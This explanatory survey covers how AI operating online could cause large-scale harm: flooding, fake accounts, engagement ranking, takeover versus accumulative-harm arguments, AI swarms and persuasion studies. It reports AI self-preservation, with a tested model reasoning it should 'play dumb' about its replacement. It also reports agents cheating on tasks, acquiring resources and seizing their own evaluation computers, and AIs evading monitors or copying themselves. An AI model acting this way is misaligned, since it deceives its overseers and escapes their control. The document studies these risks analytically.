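# How AI systems operating online could cause large-scale harm: routes, conditions and evidence

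## What large-scale harm from AI online means

Large-scale harm from AI online is harm to many people, or to institutions that many people rely on, that AI systems cause or increase by acting on the internet, such as by posting, sending messages, logging in, buying and selling. Most of these abuses, such as spam, fraud and covert propaganda, are old. It is unclear how much they will grow once software can write the messages and use websites itself. None of this requires an AI takeover, in which one AI system, or several acting together, gains power over humanity that people cannot take back.

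A large language model, or model for short, is a program trained on text to write and converse. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, that takes many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, also includes handing tasks to other agents in its definition. A bot is any program that runs an account or visits websites automatically. Bots are much older than language models, and the older ones mostly follow a fixed script, such as reposting anything that contains a certain word. A fake account is one that somebody opens under an invented or borrowed identity. Bots and fake accounts overlap less than everyday usage suggests. A bot can post earthquake warnings under its own name, and one person can run a dozen fake accounts by hand.

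Harm can reach large numbers of people by three main routes.

- **Flooding** means producing so much machine-made content that people, ranking systems or reviewers can no longer find or check the rest. Someone looking for a recipe scrolls past forty generated pages with invented cooking times before reaching one that a cook has tried.
- **Account abuse** means making fake accounts, hijacking real ones, or using accounts to get other people's accounts blocked. A message from a cousin asks for an urgent loan, and the cousin lost control of the account that morning.
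- **Amplification** means making an existing online harm larger, cheaper, faster or better aimed. A romance fraudster who could keep up a handful of conversations by hand has a model keep up hundreds. Researchers call the difference between what someone can do with AI and without it "uplift".

Real cases often combine the routes. The fraudster needs fake accounts too.

### What an abuse operation needs

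Security analysts often break an attack into steps, because a defender who blocks one step may stop the whole attack. *Toward an Information Operations Kill Chain* (Schneier, 2019) extended this method from hacking to influence operations, which are campaigns to change opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) proposed a common set of phases for many kinds of online threat. The resources needed to start are ordinary. According to Dark Reading's *Meta Proposes Revamped Approach to Online Kill Chain Frameworks*, an attacker needs at least an internet address, probably an email address or mobile phone for verification, and some way of hiding these assets. Later, the attacker must also evade detection and stay in place.

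Six needs are enough if we only want to see what AI changes. The table shows each one in a hypothetical scheme that sells worthless investments.

| Need | In the investment scheme | Does AI make it cheap? |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Advertisements, a website, weeks of friendly chat | Yes. A model can write nearly all of it. |
| Accounts | Profiles of advisers and happy customers | Partly. Names, portraits and life stories cost almost nothing, but a phone number that can receive a verification code does not come out of a model. |
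| Access to a platform | Logging in and posting from addresses that the platform does not block | Partly. An agent can do the clicking, but somebody must supply the addresses. |
| Distribution to people | Strangers who actually see the advertisement | Mostly no. Attention stays scarce however much content there is. |
| A payoff | Victims' money, in an account that the fraudster can empty | Partly. A model can do the persuading, but the money still passes through banks or other payment services. |
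| Time before it is stopped | Weeks before the platform, a bank or the police step in | Uncertain. Varied text is harder to spot than copied text, but defenders adapt. |

Distribution is the row people most often overlook. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distributing content often costs more than generating it. Cheaper writing doesn't lower the cost of distribution, and it may even leave the operator worse off, since every rival has it too.

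How long an operation can run before it is caught is harder to predict. Platforms usually find coordinated accounts because those accounts behave too much alike to be independent. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that AI-run accounts with realistic portraits, local slang and irregular posting hours could get past detectors that look for such synchrony. This is a projection, and they present it as one side of an arms race between these accounts and detectors. An operator who uses a commercial model can also be caught by the model's maker. Open-weight models remove that risk because anyone can download and run them without the maker's involvement.

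### How ranking by engagement spreads content

Distribution on social media depends heavily on ranking. Early feeds simply showed the newest posts from the accounts a user followed. Large platforms now mostly rank by engagement: software predicts how likely a given user is to like, share, answer or linger over each available post, and puts the posts with the best predictions at the top. In simplified form,

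score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

where each p is the predicted probability of one action and each w is the weight that the platform gives to that action.

In 2023, New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) pointed out a set of weights in a file that accompanied Twitter's published code. Taken at face value, the weights counted a like as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets, and a reply that the original author answered as 75. Suppose the software predicts that a holiday photograph has a 20% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a retweet and a 0.1% chance of a reply. Its score is 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.027, or about 0.15. An insulting remark with chances of 5%, 1% and 2% scores 0.025 + 0.01 + 0.54, or about 0.58. The insult scores nearly four times as high as the photograph, though it is only a quarter as likely to get a like.

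Twitter, now X, has since rebuilt the system. PPC Land reports that the code X released in January 2026 drops the hand-written features and relies on a model that analyses each user's history of likes, replies and shares. According to *x-algorithm*, xAI's public description of the code, the system still ends by calculating a weighted sum of predicted actions. It draws posts both from accounts the user follows and from a worldwide pool of everyone else's posts. The worldwide pool matters more for abuse because in principle it lets an account with no followers reach strangers.

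In a February 2023 experiment, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten posts Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest posts from accounts those users followed (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). The ranked posts were angrier and more hostile to the other political side. Users did not prefer the political posts the ranking picked for them, so the ranking was selecting posts people react to, which are not always the posts they want.

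*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week trial that 4,965 users completed in the summer of 2023. Posts in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes on average, against 2,781 in the chronological feed. A few enormous posts inflate both averages, but the gap between the medians, 933 and 40, is proportionally even larger. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the ranked feed, and posts from political activists appeared 27% more often. Users who moved from the chronological to the ranked feed shifted somewhat towards conservative positions on policy and current events (about 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index), but their party loyalties did not change. Users who moved the other way showed no measurable change, perhaps because they kept following the activists they had discovered. The trial covered one platform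 in one year, and an earlier experiment that switched off ranking on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect.

An abuse operation can spread content without paying for it if the content provokes replies. But the posts that spread most are mostly popular already, so a new post needs some initial reactions, which fake accounts can supply. Schroeder and colleagues point out that platforms have mixed incentives to stop this. Fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in revenue, but platforms would lose that revenue if their feeds became so full of rubbish that users left.

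### The 2016 operation as a baseline

The Internet Research Agency, which had close links to the Russian government, ran the best-studied influence operation from before generative AI. Its accounts posed as Americans on Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election. According to a summary by Schroeder and colleagues, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and the operation had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

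The original study is *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023). The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 Americans in April 2016, again just before the election, and once more after it. The respondents shared their Twitter account details. The researchers collected all 1.2 billion posts made over eight months by the accounts the respondents followed, then looked for posts from accounts that Twitter had identified as Russian.

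The researchers roughly estimated that 32 million Americans had at least one Russian post in their feeds, but these posts were a small part of what those feeds contained. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent had about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median respondent had none. One per cent of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. People who called themselves strong Republicans had roughly nine times as many as Democrats or independents. Most of the posts arrived through retweets by ordinary users. The researchers found no link between exposure and changes in respondents' positions on issues or their view of how far apart the candidates stood. The estimated effect on the vote was a loss of 0.18 percentage points for Donald Trump, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 to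 a gain of 0.78.

The one-line summary slightly oversimplifies the findings. The 70% figure counts appearances in feeds, not posts that people actually read. "Turnout" is also imprecise, because Eady and colleagues tested abstention only as part of a broader measure that included switching candidates and voting for a third party. And the interval does not rule out a small effect. Its upper end is about the size of Trump's margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 points, though Hillary Clinton would have needed to win other states too.

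The study has further limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Users were not randomly assigned to see the Russian posts, so the study cannot establish cause and effect. The data cover posts that were available in users' feeds, whether or not anyone read them. They come only from Twitter, leave out shared images and videos, and depend on Twitter having identified the right accounts. The study also excludes the hacking and leaking that Russia was accused of, as well as second-order effects. The campaign may have done most of its damage by convincing Americans that it had worked.

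Even so, the study is relevant to AI because it suggests that the agency had plenty of content but lacked an audience that was both large and open to persuasion. A model that writes a thousand times more posts does not supply that audience. Schroeder and colleagues accept the finding but argue that the operation was also limited by the cost and slow pace of human staff, who could not test and revise messages quickly. An AI swarm, a set of AI-run personas with lasting identities that coordinate and adapt with little human oversight, could take part in a community for months and learn what its members respond to. If they are right, AI does help with distribution, more through sustained, targeted contact than through volume. The 2016 data cannot settle this because nobody had such a swarm at the time.

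### Causes, and what "large-scale" means

The Internet Research Agency set out to deceive people. Deliberate misuse like this is the most familiar cause of harm online, but there are others.

An accident happens when a system fails at a legitimate task. For example, a shop's support bot might invent a refund rule and repeat it to 50,000 customers before anyone notices. Agents increase the risk of harm from accidents because they act on their own, which leaves people less chance to step in.

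An AI agent might also pursue an aim nobody gave it, for instance by opening spare accounts to keep running after its owner shuts it down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces an exchange from a 2024 test in which the model Claude Opus 3, faced with messages about its replacement, reasoned that it should "play dumb". The researchers had instructed it to defend its goal at all costs, so the exchange is evidence of what a model will do when given such a goal, but not that the goal would arise by itself.

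The last cause is many uses that each look harmless but together do harm. In one study that the same report cites, complaints written with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than complaints written without it. Each customer therefore has good reason to use a model, but if they all do, the complaints desk may receive more long, fluent letters than it can handle, even though nobody has misused anything. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis extends this idea to society, with many smaller AI harms weakening it until a further shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from.

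These causes can be hard to tell apart in practice. If a platform receives 10,000 near-identical posts overnight, the source may be a spammer, a programming error or an agent acting on its own, and the platform might not be able to tell which from the posts alone. The names of official categories can also mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" only for systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. An agent that opens a few accounts unasked and is blocked the next morning falls well short of that definition.

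"Large-scale" is also ambiguous. A fraud that takes $20 from each of a million people and one that takes $200,000 from each of a hundred both cost $20 million, but the second ruins people, while most victims of the first will think little of the loss and never report it. When the damage is to shared institutions, there may be no individual victim to count. Schroeder and colleagues describe an extreme case in which coordinated doubt about electoral commissions, courts or statistics offices could grow until postponing an election seemed acceptable. That harm could not be measured as a financial loss. The meaning of "systemic risk" also varies. The EU's AI Act ties the term to "large-scale harm" from general-purpose models, while many researchers use it for the side effects of wide adoption.

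The "dead internet" idea belongs with this last kind of worry. In its full form, it is a conspiracy theory that governments or companies have deliberately replaced human activity online with bots to control the population. It also includes a measurable claim, that programs now account for a large share of web traffic and of new content. Researchers can measure these two shares separately, without assuming that anybody planned the result.

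Evidence on the three routes is uneven. Theorists have argued over whether the greater danger is a single takeover or a slow accumulation of harm. Experimenters have measured how well models persuade people and coordinate with each other, first in laboratories and simulations and then in a few field trials where AI posed as people. Other researchers have counted AI-made content and tracked the prices of fake and stolen accounts, which are measures of abundance and scarcity, not of who was harmed. Companies publish case reports on operations they caught, which leave out the ones they missed. Police forces, regulators and incident databases record losses, but it is usually unclear how much of a loss is due to AI. The newest evidence comes from watching AI agents act with little supervision.

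## Arguments about a single takeover and about accumulating harm

Theorists disagree about how AI might do damage that people could never repair. In one account, AI systems much more capable than people take control and keep it. In the other, smaller harms weaken society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. Neither has happened, so the evidence consists of arguments, which we can test by asking what would have to be true at each step.

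### The takeover argument

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the idea of a single takeover to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with making it systematic. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that we might by mistake give the first superintelligence goals that lead it to wipe us out, "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". The best-known recent version is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In both versions, a capable AI has aims that conflict with people's, gains resources and a decisive advantage, and causes a loss that people cannot reverse.

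In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, a conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Soares defines superintelligence as an AI that is better than the best human at every mental task. His argument depends on developers being able to build such a system and at least one of them doing so. Kasirzadeh notes that some writers think extreme ability in a narrow field might already be dangerous enough.

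Next, the system's aims have to conflict with ours. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not be kind. This only makes bad aims possible, but Soares expects them because developers grow AI through training instead of writing it line by line. Training adjusts trillions of numbers, trillions of times. Developers understand this process but not the result, so when a model threatens a reporter, they have no faulty line of code to find and correct. The argument therefore requires that training produces aims the developers did not intend and do not manage to fix. But not knowing a system's aims is not in itself a reason to assume that they conflict with ours.

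The step about resources has to close that gap. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, systems with very different final goals would share sub-goals, such as staying switched on and gathering resources, because these help with nearly anything. In Bostrom's example, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips kills people so that they cannot turn it off, then turns their bodies into paperclips. In an example credited to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine seizes the Earth's resources to build computers that will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. A mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, found a proof in November 2026 without any such seizure, as Williams (2026) recounts in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. This shows that a hard goal is not enough to make a system seize resources, though it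 doesn't refute Minsky's example, in which the machine had the power to take anything. Seizing resources must also serve the system better than getting on with the task, and no other aim or rule may hold it back.

The internet matters most at this step because it could let a program without a body earn money through remote work, or steal it. The program could use the money to rent computing power for more copies of itself and to hire people, who may never learn who is paying them. The Cold Takes blog post *AI could defeat all of us combined* estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google. But like ordinary fraudsters, the copies would need bank accounts, phone numbers and rented servers, and the companies that provide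 these could notice them. Researchers have begun testing whether agents can sustain themselves this way.

Some AI agents have shown early signs of the acquisitive behaviour that the thesis predicts. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of agents that coordinated during the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. Cheating on tasks is far less serious than taking over the world, however, and all three writers are promoting the book's thesis.

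The AI then has to turn its resources into what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. In Kasirzadeh's analysis of the argument, each gain makes the next one easier, and nothing limits the process the way scarce prey limits predators. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman listed possible means of takeover, including cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, the threat of biological weapons, robot armies, and offers of technology to countries that cooperate. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, an AI named Sable begins its takeover while working on a large set of mathematics problems. A pandemic later comes in several waves, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a video retelling.

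A single takeover would require an AI to turn power online into power over the physical world faster than people can react. The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts this kind of claim. He argues that any intelligence solves some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that the case requires only that each generation of models be more intelligent than the last until one exceeds us, not that any model be omniscient. That is a good answer to the charge that intelligence cannot grow past the human level, but it does not settle how long even a superior mind would have to wait for a laboratory culture to grow or a factory to open.

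Finally, people must be unable to recover, so switching the system off must fail, perhaps because copies run on computers its makers don't control or because nobody is left to do it.

All five steps have to happen, so their probabilities multiply. If each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole chain is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 50% for each step, it is about 3%. These figures are invented, but they show how two people can differ tenfold about the chance of takeover while differing only moderately about each step. Soares in effect sets the later probabilities close to one, on the grounds that an opponent that outthinks us at everything would also outthink us when we tried to recover.

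### Christiano's warning and the sceptics

Paul Christiano gave the most prominent recent statement of the takeover view in November 2026. He co-invented the technique of training models on human ratings, later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. His change of mind is therefore more notable than another warning from Yudkowsky would be.

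The first of three Hinton Lectures in Toronto, on 9 November, opened with the claim that there is a high risk of AI takeover within three years. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, define takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and a president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. On this view, many people would probably die, but the definition doesn't require that, and a takeover could involve more than one system.

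Christiano says there is no quantitative model behind the warning and that any figure is subjective, but puts the chance of takeover at something like a coin flip if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Christiano's shorter-term estimates have changed. In September, Christiano put catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three, according to a Gizmodo article summarised in Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). By mid-November, in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, the estimate for the next year was nearer 10% than 1%, with about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence in that time if nobody slows down. Between the two estimates, AI had made a leap in mathematics and computer science, and an outside assessment had suggested that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. These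 developments are real evidence about the speed of progress, but much weaker evidence about whether the resulting systems would turn on people.

For that part Christiano relies on how developers train models. Training rewards high scores, and models learn to cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A capable enough system might find that the surest way to get a high score is to control the grading, and anyone who could restore the old grades would then be an obstacle. The system wouldn't need a strange final goal to reach this point. Christiano's main example is an incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and ended up controlling the computers that ran their own evaluation. Christiano and Wiblin write that the incident followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would,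 except that the agents did not come to see people as obstacles or try to take over completely. These are large exceptions, because a takeover would not happen without those steps.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), suspects that many readers disagree with Christiano about whether such an incident could grow into a takeover. Mowshowitz finds the growth plausible but lists several ways it could stop. The AI might get its reward and stop seeking further control, or it might judge the risk too high. People might also notice while they could still undo the damage.

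BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that in the second lecture Christiano projected that within four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything. They could mount cyberattacks and manipulation campaigns, create new weapons, and take control of robots and infrastructure. The cyberattacks and manipulation campaigns would use the same networks as today's fraud and propaganda.

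Dan Williams, a philosopher, published a sceptical reply to this outlook on 22 November. Williams argues that revolutions on this scale are rare, so a forecast of the largest and fastest one in history, within a few years, needs extraordinary evidence. Self-improvement may be slower than predicted, superintelligence more uneven, and the effect on society more gradual. Williams does not claim that AI is about to stall, and concedes that none of the sceptical arguments is decisive and that forecasters who expected rapid progress have done better than many of their critics. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached that score in July 2025.

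In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming independent actors in it, and object to treating it as a separate species. By late 2026 some of the other disagreements had narrowed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil puts the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Both think even a 20% chance calls for a plan.

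Speed matters to the takeover argument because a decisive advantage comes from advancing faster than others. If the same abilities arrived over twenty years and many companies and governments had them, defenders would have similar tools to meet each advance in attack. A slower pace would not remove the conflict of aims, though, and it would leave more time for harm to accumulate.

### How smaller harms could accumulate

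Kasirzadeh calls the takeover view the decisive hypothesis, which concerns "abrupt large-scale events that lead to humanity's extinction" or to a decline from which humanity cannot recover. In the accumulative hypothesis, many lesser disruptions, none of them catastrophic alone, add up over the years and weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Part of the dispute is about how to define an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as a single decisive event, which rules out the accumulative kind regardless of the evidence.

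The causal chain comes from systems analysis, the study of how parts of a complex system affect one another. A small disturbance spreads along the links between systems, as the failure of one power station can spread through a grid. It grows when one system's error becomes another's input, or when its effects strengthen their own cause. Online, this might begin with fraudsters who clone voices. People stop trusting calls from their bank, so they ignore its real warnings and the next fraud works better. Past some threshold, a small disturbance is enough to change how the whole system behaves. Kasirzadeh contrasts the two hypotheses on three points.

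| | Decisive hypothesis | Accumulative hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the disruption | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each with local effects |
| How it spreads | Almost everywhere, through systems that depend on it | Along particular links between clusters of systems |
| How it develops | Rapid acceleration in one direction | Slow build-up, with partial recoveries, until a trigger |

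The illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040. Fabricated media have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals run networks of hijacked household devices, and surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and already unstable markets crash. Years of disinformation have left people unwilling to trust official instructions, and unrest spreads. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate and drift into regional wars.

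The scenario is coherent, but its trigger is much larger than the hypothesis requires. Under the hypothesis, a modest disturbance could bring down a fragile society, but the scenario uses simultaneous blackouts on three continents, which would be a catastrophe even for a healthy one. The scenario also depends heavily on lost jobs and engineered diseases. Flooding, account abuse and amplification contribute directly to its distrust and hijacked devices, but these are only part of what causes the global collapse.

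Whether harms accumulate at all depends on repair. In a deliberately crude model, let R be the size of the largest shock a society can survive. Each year new harms reduce it by h and repairs restore r:

R next year = R this year − h + r

If a society starts with resilience R = 100, loses h = 12 a year to harms and recovers r = 10, its resilience falls by 2 a year and reaches 40 after 30 years. A shock of 50, which it would have survived at the start, would then destroy it. If r were 12, the damage would not accumulate, however unpleasant each year's harms were. Kasirzadeh expects r to shrink over time, because damaged institutions are worse at correcting errors. Nobody has measured h or r for a whole society.

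People have repaired online harms before. At its height, spam made up most of the world's email. Filters kept email usable, though they sometimes discard real messages and give a few large providers power over what arrives. Schroeder and colleagues mention newer adjustments: growing public scepticism towards unverified content, migration to smaller communities, and more reliance on verified news outlets. Some of these move the damage elsewhere. People who retreat to private groups may have better conversations, but they hear from fewer people who disagree with them, and moderation passes into private hands.

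Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but most economies revived within a few years, as an optimist about recovery would predict. Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, and answers that the complexity is realistic and calls for monitoring and simulation. That is a reasonable research programme, but until somebody specifies a threshold, the hypothesis is consistent with any amount of harm short of collapse and any amount of recovery.

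### Losing control gradually

Two other accounts fall between sudden takeover and slow erosion. The earlier, also by Christiano, is *What failure looks like* (2019), which describes two kinds of failure that might overlap. In one, people use machine learning to pursue whatever they can measure. A company can measure clicks or reported satisfaction more easily than whether its customers are better off. As such systems take over more decisions, the measured targets drift away from what people want, and people gradually lose the ability to notice or change course.

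In the other kind, training happens to favour systems that seek influence, because influence is useful for performing well at many tasks. These systems behave well as long as doing so benefits them. Then a crisis, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, disrupts normal controls. Many systems misbehave at once, and people can no longer replace them. The loss of control is sudden, but years of growing dependence on the systems have made it possible. The main differences from the paperclip story are that control passes to many systems and that people hand over much of it voluntarily.

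*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how harm could accumulate without a sudden takeover. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs need singers. If AI does these jobs more cheaply, institutions lose a practical reason to look after people, even if no AI ever deceives or attacks anyone. These effects reinforce one another. For example, wealth that no longer depends on human labour can buy political influence, which then leads to laws that favour more automation.

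Kulveit and colleagues' argument, unlike Kasirzadeh's, does not require society to break down. The economy could grow every year while people lose their say in it. But the argument still has demanding conditions. AI must replace people in most of the roles that give them leverage, and voters and owners must fail to secure their position by law while they still can. One of the paper's authors treats the fast and slow routes as compatible. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), this author says that humanity could lose all power and die out either quickly, through a "rogue AI" event, or gradually, and that such an outcome may be more likely than not.

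### AI swarms as a route to accumulating harm

Most of these accounts say little about what the systems would actually do online. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* is more specific. It appeared in the journal *Science* in January 2026, and Bostrom is among its 22 authors. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five features:

- The agents keep lasting identities and memories.
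- They coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content.
- They adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to people's responses.
- They need little human oversight.
- They can operate across several platforms.

Unlike scripted bots, a swarm could test many versions of a message at once and adapt the successful ones to each community. Researchers have begun to study in the laboratory how well agents coordinate in this way. In this definition, the swarm's operators choose its objective, so it could cause harm even if the AI's aims did not conflict with its makers'.

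The most basic harm is false consensus. A swarm posts the same idea in communities that have little contact with each other, and its accounts like one another's posts. People who see agreement in so many places adjust their own views, since most of us rely partly on what others seem to think.

This also damages the wisdom of crowds, the tendency of many independent guesses to average out close to the truth. Standard statistics shows how fragile that is. If n people's errors have an average correlation of ρ, their combined judgement is only as precise as that of

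n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With 1,000 people and a correlation of just 0.1, that comes to about 10. A swarm that gave everyone the same misleading cue would raise the correlation, and it could also push the average itself in the wrong direction, which no number of extra people would correct. The calculation doesn't say how much correlation a real swarm could produce. Ordinary news and gossip produce plenty already.

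Schroeder and colleagues describe further ways swarms could cause harm. Swarms could give each community its own version of events, making it harder for groups to agree. They could direct thousands of apparently unconnected insults at a journalist or politician until the target withdraws from public life. They could also fill the web with text meant for the crawlers that collect training data, so that future models repeat it. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of domains that few humans visit, may already be doing this. The copying pattern suggests that the network is aimed at crawlers, but doesn't show how much it has changed any model.

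A swarm of fake accounts could still do harm after it is detected. Once people know that many accounts are fake, they may dismiss real ones as well, and some operators would welcome that. If platforms respond by favouring verified and well-known accounts, ordinary users lose their audience, and public debate moves back towards a few people broadcasting to everyone else. The defence then adds to the harm, which is the sort of compounding Kasirzadeh describes.

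Schroeder and colleagues call these pathways "conditional claims". The pathways are most likely where ranking systems, advertising markets and moderation reward coordinated messages of uncertain origin. Platforms want to keep their users, which would limit the damage, although they might tolerate some fakery rather than try to eliminate it. The article therefore describes a plausible mechanism without estimating how often it would work. The harm it describes is also much less severe than civilisational collapse.

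### Where the two accounts meet

In Patel's interview, Shulman describes a takeover by many AIs that would all prefer to be in control and that act at the same moment. No single AI would have to outmatch humanity, but the AIs would need to share an interest in acting together and coordinate without anyone stopping them. A common safety plan, in which developers use some AIs to monitor others, would be weaker in this case because the monitors might join the takeover. But a larger conspiracy is more likely to be exposed, since any member could reveal it, and AIs from rival companies may have little in common. Copies of one model are more worrying, because a flaw in one is likely to be present in all of them.

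It is less clear whether accumulated harm would make a takeover easier. Christiano's 2019 essay suggests that it could, since the sudden failure it describes happens during a crisis. A government that had lost the public's trust would struggle to convince people that an AI had escaped and that they should disconnect their machines. The criminal trade in stolen accounts, rented servers and people who move money for a fee would be as useful to an AI as it is to fraudsters. And the more work companies hand to AI, the more they lose by switching it off.

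But harm also provokes defences. An escaped agent would find it harder to open an account at a bank that has spent years fighting automated fraud, and a public incident can prompt precautions that a theoretical warning did not. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the harm. Fraud victims complain and companies lose money, so somebody has a reason to fix the problem. Lost trust causes nobody a direct financial loss, and officials who try to restore it have to persuade people who no longer believe them.

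## Laboratory experiments and simulations of AI persuasion and coordination

Schroeder and colleagues' argument about AI swarms depends on models that can change people's minds and agents that can work together with little human help. Researchers have tested both abilities, but mostly separately. In the persuasion experiments, people who know they are in a study talk to one model at a time, while the coordination experiments test many agents acting together with other agents as their audience.

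### Persuasion in paid conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest persuasion experiments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 paid adult participants in the UK each rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one of 19 models, and rated the statement again. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues. In the average condition, they moved final ratings by 9.4 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. That average could reflect nearly everyone shifting a little or a few people changing their minds completely. A month after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original shift.

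In a *Nature* article published in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change people's support for election candidates. First, 2,306 US citizens said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The researchers then randomly paired each participant with a chatbot that argued for one of the two, and participants knew it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, with about a third of it left after a month. The effect was larger among people who opposed the chatbot's candidate. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025).

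David Rand, a senior researcher on both projects, described the US result to Scientific American as "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than that of campaign advertisements. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points. About one in ten respondents there changed how they said they would vote if the election were held that day, Rand told the news agency AFP (The Star, *Studies*, 2025). Effects also reached double digits in Massachusetts, where the chatbots argued about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Views on an unfamiliar ballot measure are probably easier to change than views on Trump, about whom nearly every American already had an opinion.

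### What makes the conversations persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of tailoring an AI's arguments to each person, such as giving the model the participant's own explanation of their view. Tailoring increased persuasion by less than half a point on average, although many people worry that AI will persuade this way. Larger models were more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o, probably of the same size, differed by 3.5 points, so how a developer trains a model after the initial stage can matter more than size.

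The researchers also built a second model to predict which replies would persuade. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the second model picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator could therefore get a persuasive chatbot without a leading company's model or permission.

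Of the eight strategies the researchers put in the models' instructions, concentrating on facts and evidence was the most persuasive. Models told to do this moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the participant's moral values moved opinion less than either. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

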